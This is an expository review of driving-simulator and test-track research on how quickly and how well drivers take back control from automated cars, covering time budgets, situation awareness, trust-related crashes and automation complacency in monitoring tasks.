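Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a typical experiment with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task, tracking the position of a blue box. After 30 to 60 seconds, the driver heard three beeps and saw a message on the windscreen. A crash was blocking the lane seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres away. The driver had to drop the memory task, take control, move into the left lane, pass the crash and move back. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and easier or harder versions of the memory task.

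Researchers usually time four moments in a takeover: when the driver's gaze begins to move, when it reaches the road, when the hands touch the wheel, and when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. In German simulator tests that allowed seven seconds for the takeover, drivers looked at the road after about 0.9 seconds, touched the wheel after about 1.8, and first steered or braked after about 2.9.

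The last moment is the hardest to define, because just resting a hand on the wheel will move it slightly. Many researchers count an input only when the wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of the way down. Others count any movement or set a different limit, so the takeover times measured in two experiments can differ even when people behave the same way.

Drivers seem to return their hands to the wheel at much the same speed whatever is happening on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), cites two studies in which drivers took nearly the same time to get physically ready in different situations. The time to their first deliberate input varies much more. In an experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues (2016), which the review includes, young drivers with no other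 task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. They probably spent most of the extra second looking around and deciding what to do.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies provided 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one experimental condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that time.

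Average times to resume control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In an experiment near the lower end, people braked as soon as they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. In one at the upper end, the takeover request was a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures how much the 520 averages differ from each other, not how much individual drivers differ. Suppose that in each of two experiments half of the drivers take two seconds and half take four. Both averages are three seconds, so the standard deviation of the averages is zero, even though some drivers take twice as long as others. The 1.45 seconds therefore can't be used to estimate how many drivers are too slow. Some drivers must also have been faster than the shortest average, and some slower than the longest.

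To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment that differed in only one respect:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Five or fewer studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | |
| Visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | |
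| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Yes |

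Looking at a mounted screen delayed drivers much less than holding a device did. Someone watching a film on a mounted screen only has to look up, while someone holding a phone also has to put it down. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices when a takeover could be urgent. Regulation 157 covers the car's own screens but not the driver's phone, so it addresses only the smaller delay.

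Because people respond faster with practice, the average takeover times are probably too short for real driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first. The drivers in Delft had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine requests in one session. A driver on a real motorway may not have seen a takeover request for months, and will probably respond more like a participant on the first attempt, who took about a second longer.

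Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. It can give a rough estimate for the driver in the opening example, who was reading e-mail on a phone. The model starts from 2.15 seconds, the time for an urgent request with a sound, made to a driver who is looking at something else but has free hands and no other vehicles to consider. Holding a phone multiplies this by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds. Having to take other vehicles into account multiplies it by 1.20, to 3.25 seconds. Having about ten seconds to respond makes the situation less urgent, which multiplies the time by 1.28, to about 4.2 seconds. This is well within the ten seconds the regulation normally guarantees, but it is an average based mostly on simulator data.

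Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis conducted a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, which NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, has summarized. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that people take longer when they have more time, though only by about 1.8% for each extra second. But they found that takeover times were shorter in heavier traffic, perhaps because drivers are more attentive then, and longer when requests were urgent. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases.

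Körber and colleagues varied the traffic for the same drivers and found longer takeover times in denser traffic. At least for drivers who have to change lanes, this is better evidence of traffic's effect than comparisons across studies, because studies with heavy traffic may also differ in their alerts, roads or participants.

### Why people use the time they are given

Drivers who have more time take longer to resume control, even though their reflexes are no slower. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from traffic psychologist Heikki Summala's work on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. A driver with two seconds to spare brakes at once, but one with fifteen has time, and good reason, to check the mirrors and adjust the seat first.

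People given extra time to resume control use only a small part of it. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and their takeover times averaged 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. Increasing the time from 3 to 15 seconds therefore added about one second to the takeover time and left the other eleven for the manoeuvre. In two other experiments in the review, three extra seconds made almost no difference to the takeover time.

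An average takeover time does not measure how long people need. If drivers given five seconds to take over do it in two, they may have responded well, or they may have skipped checking the mirrors because a crash was coming. A short time limit also restricts what researchers can record, since nobody can take over in four seconds if the car hits the obstacle after three. Zhang and colleagues point out that reported averages leave out people who never responded, so if nine drivers take over in two seconds and the tenth does nothing, the average is still two seconds.

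Motivation may also explain why age seems to matter so little. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent difference in experiments that compared, for instance, groups with average ages of 20 and 70. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait, or may get less absorbed in other tasks. However, *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, a simulator study of 76 drivers, found that older people took longer to respond and make decisions, although 20 seconds was enough for the drivers to take over.

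### How long the budget should be

A time budget has to be longer than the takeover time, or the driver would first touch the brake at the moment of impact. Liang and colleagues call the difference the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

If the driver has to stop, the minimum buffer depends on the car's speed and how hard it brakes. A car travelling at *v* metres per second and slowing at a steady *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so the driver must start braking at least that long before the budget runs out. At 120 km/h (33.3 metres per second), the buffer must be about 2.4 seconds for hard braking at 7 m/s² and about 5.6 seconds for gentler braking at 3 m/s². With a seven-second budget, the driver must therefore start within 4.6 seconds if braking hard, or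 within 1.4 seconds if braking gently, which is before many drivers have their hands back on the wheel.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the buffer from experiments by subtracting takeover times from the budgets that researchers had recommended. In the ten studies with enough information, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, for a total budget of 8.65 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

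The six-second figure depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In six of the ten studies, they recommended the longest budget they had tested, and in two more they had tested only one. A study that compares only four and seven seconds can't show whether ten would be better still. One recommendation of 15 seconds also raises the mean recommended budget from about 7.9 to 8.65 seconds.

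Researchers have most often tested giving drivers seven seconds to resume control, but several of them doubt that this is enough. Christian Gold and colleagues, who helped to make the seven-second interval popular, found that drivers given that long still understood the traffic around them poorly. Among the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one gives seven seconds as the minimum for a fully distracted driver, and another gives ten seconds as adequate. Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers ten seconds. In one study, seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but unnecessarily long at 80 km/h.

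Researchers also disagree about how long the time budget should be because they judge it by different criteria. Wan and Wu, who wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe, tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Yin and Pan asked older people how the takeover felt and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang and colleagues argue that results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is less certain. A driver who gets a request long before a hazard is visible may take it for a false alarm, and the earlier evidence on false alarms suggests that the driver could then respond less readily to the next request. But Liang and colleagues offer the curve as a hypothesis and don't measure where it peaks. Their "results" combine safety with comfort and efficiency, so a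 budget past the peak could annoy drivers without endangering them.

A longer time budget also requires the car to detect the problem sooner. At 120 km/h, the car must detect a stopped vehicle from 233 metres away to give seven seconds' notice, and from 333 metres to give ten. Zhang and colleagues would rather engineers extend this range, with better sensors or messages between vehicles, than design new kinds of takeover request that might save a fraction of a second.

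### The slowest drivers

A warning that gives the average driver enough time to take over can still come too late for many others. Takeover times are usually right-skewed, because nobody can respond much faster than average but some people respond far more slowly. Crashes are most likely when drivers respond slowly.

The experiment by Körber and colleagues can show how large this group might be. Their young drivers in dense traffic had a mean takeover time of 3.52 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. This standard deviation does describe differences between drivers. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The standard deviation σ and mean μ of those logarithms are

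σ = √ln(1 + (1.17 / 3.52)²) ≈ 0.324

μ = ln(3.52) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.206

Roughly one driver in 90 would take longer than seven seconds to resume control. The natural logarithm of seven is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.206) / 0.324, or about 2.3, standard deviations above the mean of the log times, and about 1.1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If the times themselves formed a bell curve, without the long tail, the figure would be about one in 700.

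Those drivers would not yet have touched the controls when the car reached the obstacle. Others would respond too late to stop. By the braking calculation above, a driver at 120 km/h has to start braking hard within 4.6 seconds, and about 16% of drivers on the same curve would take longer. Some of them could steer around the obstacle instead, but this is harder in dense traffic.

If people had ten seconds to resume control, the share who take longer than that would fall from one in 90 to about one in 2,800. The real improvement would be somewhat smaller, because people take longer when they have more time.

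Anything that slows the average driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers most. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times are more spread out in conditions where people are slower on average, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. If holding a phone added 1.33 seconds to the mean of 3.52 seconds and the standard deviation grew in proportion, the share of drivers who take longer than seven seconds would rise from one in 90 to about one in 10.

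These figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because Körber and colleagues had fewer than 20 drivers in that group and could not have measured a one-in-90 event. The curve also leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep or collapsed. They may not respond however much time the car gives them, so their safety depends on whether it can stop by itself. Because of such cases, Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash rates or to decide what time budget is safe.

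### Budgets that adapt to the driver

A car could give more notice to a driver who is likely to be slow to resume control. It would predict how long the driver needs to take over, add a buffer, and send the request early enough to allow for both. Cameras can show where the driver is looking, and sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver's hands and feet are ready. The car also has some information about the traffic and the road. Liang and colleagues consider hands, feet and traffic better-established predictors of takeover time than heart rate or other signs of mental state.

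Liang and colleagues gave all 57 drivers in the Delft experiment the same seven-second budget, and all of them avoided a crash. Drivers who took over within one or two seconds, leaving a buffer of five or six, did best. They braked less sharply, felt safer and were more satisfied. This may be because they had more time left, or because quick drivers were more skilled or had an easier situation. Researchers would have to vary the budget to separate these explanations.

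After each takeover, the drivers used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted the most time. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule that sets the time budget by adding 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, or 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget.

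This is a modest gain over a weak baseline. Most of the drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might also have come closer to what they wanted, without any prediction. Because the rule jumps at three seconds, a driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds would, oddly, get more time in total (9.25 seconds) than one predicted to take 3.1 seconds (8.4 seconds).

No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget, so the experiment can't show whether such budgets make takeovers safer. Adaptive budgets also work only if the car has time to spare. When another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the car has to request a takeover or brake immediately, even if its driver is likely to respond slowly.

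### From the simulator to the road

Drivers on real roads have responded faster than most people in simulators. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) examined how drivers reacted when automation reached its limits. According to Liang and colleagues, the data covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The average across all takeovers was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. Because 1.14 seconds is so close to the lowest manufacturer's average, most of the takeovers must have come from manufacturers with short times.

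Comparing takeover times in these cars with those in simulators reveals little about ordinary drivers. The people in the cars were test drivers trained to watch the road and step in, whereas many simulator participants were deliberately given something else to do. A test driver's one-second takeover shows what a prepared person can do, but it doesn't show how quickly someone reading e-mail would respond.

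Simulators could make people look either slower or faster than they would be on the road. Zhang and colleagues note that people in a simulator face no real danger, so they may be less inclined to hurry. But the sessions are short, and according to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that participants don't have time to become bored or tired, or to start trusting the automation too much. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may still be a good guide to which conditions make people slower, even if the exact times would differ on a road.

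Most experiments also create an emergency, although many real handovers would be routine, such as when a car approaches its planned motorway exit. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied routine handovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people drove a simulator at 70 mph and needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was nothing critical ahead. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

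The slowest of these drivers may have been able to respond faster, since they had no reason to hurry. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that people with another task took longer to respond. In it, Stanton argues that designers should allow for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median. This is much easier for a planned exit than for a sudden obstacle, because a car following a planned route can announce the exit a minute ahead and let the driver choose when to take the wheel.

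## Why a fast response can still be a bad one

A takeover time records when a driver first steers or brakes, but doesn't show whether that was the right thing to do. Drivers who are short of time may act before they know where the other vehicles are and how fast those vehicles are moving.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared two warning times in a BMW simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway while 32 BMW employees did a visual search task on a tablet. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and would ask if it needed them. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash, and a takeover request sounded. Half of the drivers were then five seconds from the crash and half were seven. They could stop or move into the middle lane, which was clear.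 Other employees drove the same route manually and got no alert.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automation | 15 | 13 |
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

The drivers who had five seconds to respond started braking about a second sooner, but they checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often, and more of them braked instead of simply steering around the crash. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

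Peak acceleration measures how hard a driver braked or swerved. The difference between the five-second and seven-second time budgets could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), so this experiment is only weak evidence that a shorter budget makes driving harsher. The difference between automated and manual driving is clearer. Even with seven seconds, drivers taking over from automation reached about twice the peak acceleration of manual drivers who had five, although the manual groups contained only eight and five people.

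In both automated groups, most drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes. This caused no collisions because the researchers had left the middle lane empty. Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to accidents with either time budget.

When drivers have little time to take over, they may start quickly by skipping checks that a good manoeuvre depends on. A fast response isn't bad in itself, though, and in the Delft experiment the drivers who took over soonest did best.

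### Awareness and mental load

Those checks give a driver situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley describes as perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A driver about to change lanes has to see the van in the mirror, realise that it is catching up and foresee that it will soon be alongside.

Nobody can directly observe how well a driver understands a situation, so researchers ask drivers about it or track their eyes. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, did both with the 57 Delft drivers. After each takeover, the drivers rated how well they had understood the situation, how alert they had been, how much attention they had to spare and how well they could anticipate the next steps. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.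 Ratings can be wrong because a driver who never saw the van has no reason to report poor awareness. Eye tracking can record a glance at the mirror, but the driver may not have taken in what was there.

The researchers also measured spare capacity, which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. They trained statistical models to predict how each of 466 takeovers went. Drivers with better situation awareness responded sooner, especially in their reflexive first movements. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the takeover, as measured by the drivers' own ratings and the car's path. This suggests that a driver can be aware enough to react promptly but too stretched to drive well. However, the drivers rated their capacity after each takeover, so some may have felt capable because it had gone well.

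*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which the type of hazard affected people's driving more than added mental load did. Drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task before meeting either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. They responded faster and more steadily to the crash, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian were longer and more variable. The pedestrian takeovers may not have been worse, since it can be sensible to wait and see which way a pedestrian will go.

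### How long control takes to settle

When automation switches off, drivers may need much longer to drive steadily again than to take the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 people in a University of Leeds simulator, driving on a motorway with gentle bends and a 70 mph speed limit. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver then had control for a minute.

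In both drives, people made few steering corrections for about ten seconds after taking over. The corrections then increased sharply, and the car wandered more within its lane. Steering and lane position settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at 70 mph has travelled more than a kilometre. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze also remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Their gaze was steadier after the regular handovers, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because in the other drive people had to take over only when they were already distracted.

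Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as a delay before drivers resumed control. It's also possible that the car needed little steering at first, because the automation had left it in the middle of its lane. Since no one drove manually the whole time, the experiment shows when the measurements stopped changing, but not whether they had returned to normal.

Other researchers still use the 40-second figure. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024) cites it as a reason to measure how much speed and lane position vary over the 30 seconds after a takeover. A single value for that whole period can fail to show a few dangerous seconds at the start.

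Studies in real cars have been more encouraging. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on public roads in which all drivers had stable control within five seconds. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people on a Swedish test track played a game on a tablet while the car followed another vehicle. They got a takeover request 9 to 11 seconds before reaching a course of traffic cones that imitated roadworks. Everyone took over in good time and nobody crashed, whether the automation had been on for 4.5 minutes or 14. After taking over, they drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly more than when driving manually.

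Pipkorn and colleagues note that most simulators don't reproduce the forces a driver feels in a real car, which could make control harder to regain. This can't fully explain the difference between the simulator and test-track results, because the Leeds simulator did move. The test-track drivers were also going more slowly, at no more than about 70 km/h, and had already driven through the cones twice. No single settling time applies to every takeover, and an engineer who allowed only five seconds would be relying on the most favourable evidence.

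### Watching the road and still crashing

Drivers can look straight at a hazard and still fail to act. In two of the three test-track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers supervised a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds ahead of the test car. The test car did not brake or warn the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

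Sixteen of the drivers had read instructions beforehand about the system's limits and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had received more detailed training, which explained that the car might not respond to objects in its lane. The car also reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away too much. These reminders got drivers to look back at the road but did not prevent the crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object.

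Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the same 76 drivers more closely. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who said afterwards that they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed. In both groups, the typical driver first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, but the typical low-trust driver started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.1 seconds for the typical high-trust driver. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

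Holding the wheel did not help drivers avoid a crash. Among the 60 drivers with the detailed training, nine of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. Even so, under Regulation 157, the driver's grip on the wheel and direction of gaze can be enough for a car to hand over control.

Expectation may not fully explain why drivers hit the object. They rated their trust after the event, so someone who had just hit a rubbish bag might have said they trusted the car to make sense of what they had done. Some also said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, since they knew they were in a test, so the 28% can't be used to estimate how often drivers would crash on real roads. Trust alone didn't determine the outcome either, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

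An alert might have prevented some of these crashes by telling drivers that the car would not act. Pipkorn and colleagues propose testing this in the same situation. The cone experiment doesn't settle the question, because its drivers had more time and knew what the cones looked like.

### What counts as a good takeover

Researchers judge the quality of a takeover in several ways, and each leaves something out:

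| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting what was ahead | Vehicles beside or behind the car |
| Peak acceleration | The hardest braking or swerving | Whether the driver had to brake or swerve that hard |
| Lane deviation | How much the car moved from side to side | Whether the driver meant to move |
| Crashes | Whether the car hit anything | Near misses, and mistakes that did no harm by luck |
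| Drivers' ratings | How safe or satisfied they felt | Dangers they never noticed |

Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the object ahead if neither changed speed:

time to collision = distance to the object / closing speed

The minimum is the lowest value this reaches during the takeover. It can give the opposite verdict to peak acceleration, even for two drivers with the same takeover time. Suppose both are travelling at 120 km/h, have seven seconds before they reach a stopped car, and start braking after two. One brakes hard, at 7 m/s², and the other gently, at 3.5 m/s². Both stop in time:

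| | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2 s | 2 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 5.0 s | 2.1 s |
| Peak deceleration | 7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Distance left after stopping | 87 m | 8 m |

The hard braker did better than the gentle one on time to collision but worse on acceleration. On an empty road, the extra 79 metres are worth some discomfort, but with a lorry close behind, hard braking could cause a crash. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that researchers have set thresholds for satisfactory takeovers using measures such as acceleration, lane departure and steering speed. The hard braker would fail an acceleration limit of 5 m/s² whether or not the lorry was there.

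A measure can also reflect the situation at takeover more than what the driver did. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied drivers taking over from partial automation on real roads, probably without a request in most cases. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the moment of takeover. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

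Time to collision would fall at first after a takeover even if the driver responded well. A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. Half a second later, if braking has not yet taken effect, it has 3.5 seconds. Comparing the seconds before and after a takeover therefore shows that the danger often continues after the driver steps in, but not who caused it or whether people drove worse than the automation.

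Comparing automated driving with manual driving is more useful for judging the effect of automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision when using partial automation than when driving manually. In manual driving, most had acted before the hazard fully developed.

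Engineers would like a car to recognise a bad takeover in time to help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* that reaction time and eyes on the road only weakly predict how well someone will drive in the first few seconds of a takeover. Their model assumes that drivers misjudge distances, are wary of objects that approach quickly, and act after a delay. It estimates how strong these effects are from the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and updates the estimates during the takeover. In a test with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver.

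A car that used such predictions to correct its driver would still need a definition of a bad takeover. If it treated all hard braking as a mistake, it might ease off the brakes when the driver was braking for a child the car's sensors had missed.

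## Watching a system that rarely fails

An alert system is silent most of the time, but a driver using partial automation still has to watch the road because the car may miss a hazard and give no warning. Researchers have found several reasons why people are bad at this. Attention declines the longer someone watches, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also tend to overlook things that seldom appear, even when they have only just started looking. And when a machine has usually worked well, people may check it less than its error rate warrants, which is called automation complacency. A rest can help restore attention, but it doesn't change how rare hazards are or how much people trust the machine.

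### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, had people watch a pointer that moved one step each second around a blank dial. Twelve times in every half hour, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse.

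Many researchers now think people get worse at watching over time because it is hard mental work that uses up attention faster than they can restore it. Another explanation is nearly the opposite, that watchers get bored and drift off because they have so little to do. Evidence from driving supports the first explanation. In a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, people who watched for hazards that the car might not handle detected fewer of them as time went on. They did worse when they had more to monitor, and they reported a high workload and stress.

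### Looking for something rare

Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled X-rays of baggage. They varied only how often a picture contained a tool:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When nearly every search finds nothing, people give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets. Some of these misses may have happened because people pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer in a similar task, the increase in misses largely disappeared.

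Radiologists reading real mammograms also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening practice, where few cases have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Automation can make hazards rarer for the person who has to find them. Suppose that one scene in ten contains a hazard, and that a person working alone misses 16% of the hazards, as in Wolfe's task. If a machine deals with 90 of every 100 hazards, only about one in a hundred of the scenes left to the person contains a hazard, so the person misses 30% of the remaining ten, or three. Together, the person and machine miss three hazards in 100, compared with 16 for the person alone. But a designer who assumed that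 people would stay as careful as before would expect only 1.6 misses. The person could also miss more than three, because the hazards that a machine misses may be ones that people find hard to see too.

### The green light that stayed on

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether people stop checking a machine that seems dependable. Their 24 participants used a joystick to track a target and moved fuel between an aircraft's tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks, but also that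 the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 or nine of the 16. For the other half, it switched between these two levels from one block to the next. Both halves did about equally well in the first block. After that, the people whose software was constant caught far fewer of the faults it missed than the other half did.

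Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report two experiments, with 40 people in all, comparing software of constant and varying reliability. In each group, the software caught an average of about 72% of the faults. People whose software varied in reliability caught about 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software was constant caught about a third. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Together, people and software caught about 94% of all faults with varying reliability and 81% with constant reliability.

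The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment to imitate a complete breakdown. The people used to consistent software improved but still caught fewer faults than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who use a machine that always behaves the same way form an opinion of it early and don't revise it.

Complacency seems to depend heavily on competition between tasks. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly everything the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied. An earlier simulation of air traffic control also found no evidence that a computer aid made people worse at catching the conflicts it missed. In these experiments, complacency appeared when people had something else to do, unlike the vigilance decrement, which appears in people who have nothing to do except watch.

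The software in the gauge experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, so it was much less reliable than any automation a car company would sell. People may become more complacent when automation is more reliable, but these results can't show how much more.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that always worked. Some of the students also had an automated aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention, but it failed to do so on six occasions. On those occasions, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded 97% of the time. An alert system can therefore cause many people to miss an event that nearly all of them would have noticed without it. The aid also gave some prompts that the gauges showed to be wrong, and students followed most of them.

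### When checking less makes sense

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that these results occur because people who trust a machine move their attention from the automated task to the tasks they must do themselves. Someone may look at the gauges less often, or look at them without taking in what they show. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

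Other researchers, particularly Neville Moray, objected that missing a failure does not prove someone was complacent. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever goes wrong least often. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often people should have looked and show that they looked less often.

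The rule is the same as for checking an alert: a look is worthwhile if its cost, *K*, is less than the chance of finding a failure times the cost of missing one, *L*. If the machine misses *r* failures per second, and each can still be put right for *w* seconds, that chance is about *r* × *w* for someone who looks only occasionally. The condition is therefore

*r* × *w* × *L* > *K*

In the gauge experiment, the better software missed two faults in 600 seconds, and people had ten seconds to correct each one. Any one look therefore had about a 1 in 30 chance of finding a fault, so looking made sense only if a missed fault was more than 30 times as bad as the distraction. With the worse software, which missed seven faults, a missed fault had to be only about nine times as bad. The researchers didn't specify how bad a missed fault was compared with a distraction, so nobody can say whether the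 participants looked too rarely.

However, this reasoning doesn't explain the whole pattern. If people were judging whether checking was worth the effort, they should have caught a larger share of faults when the software missed seven than when it missed two. There was no significant difference between those groups, although each had only about six people. And people whose software varied in reliability, missing four or five faults on average, caught a much larger share than either group.

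In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey measured checking directly. They gave engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the students looked up. The students looked up less than they needed to. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more than those who had only been told that it could make them. People seem to learn something from experiencing a failure that they don't learn from a warning, which also fits the better results with software that varied.

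The same calculation gives a clearer answer for driving. Suppose a car misses a hazard once in 1,000 hours, and the driver has five seconds to see it. The chance that any one glance finds a missed hazard is about 1 in 720,000. If each glance takes one second away from something else, looking is worthwhile as long as the driver would give up more than 720,000 seconds, or 200 hours, to avoid a crash. Almost anyone would do so to avoid a crash at motorway speed, so the driver should keep looking.

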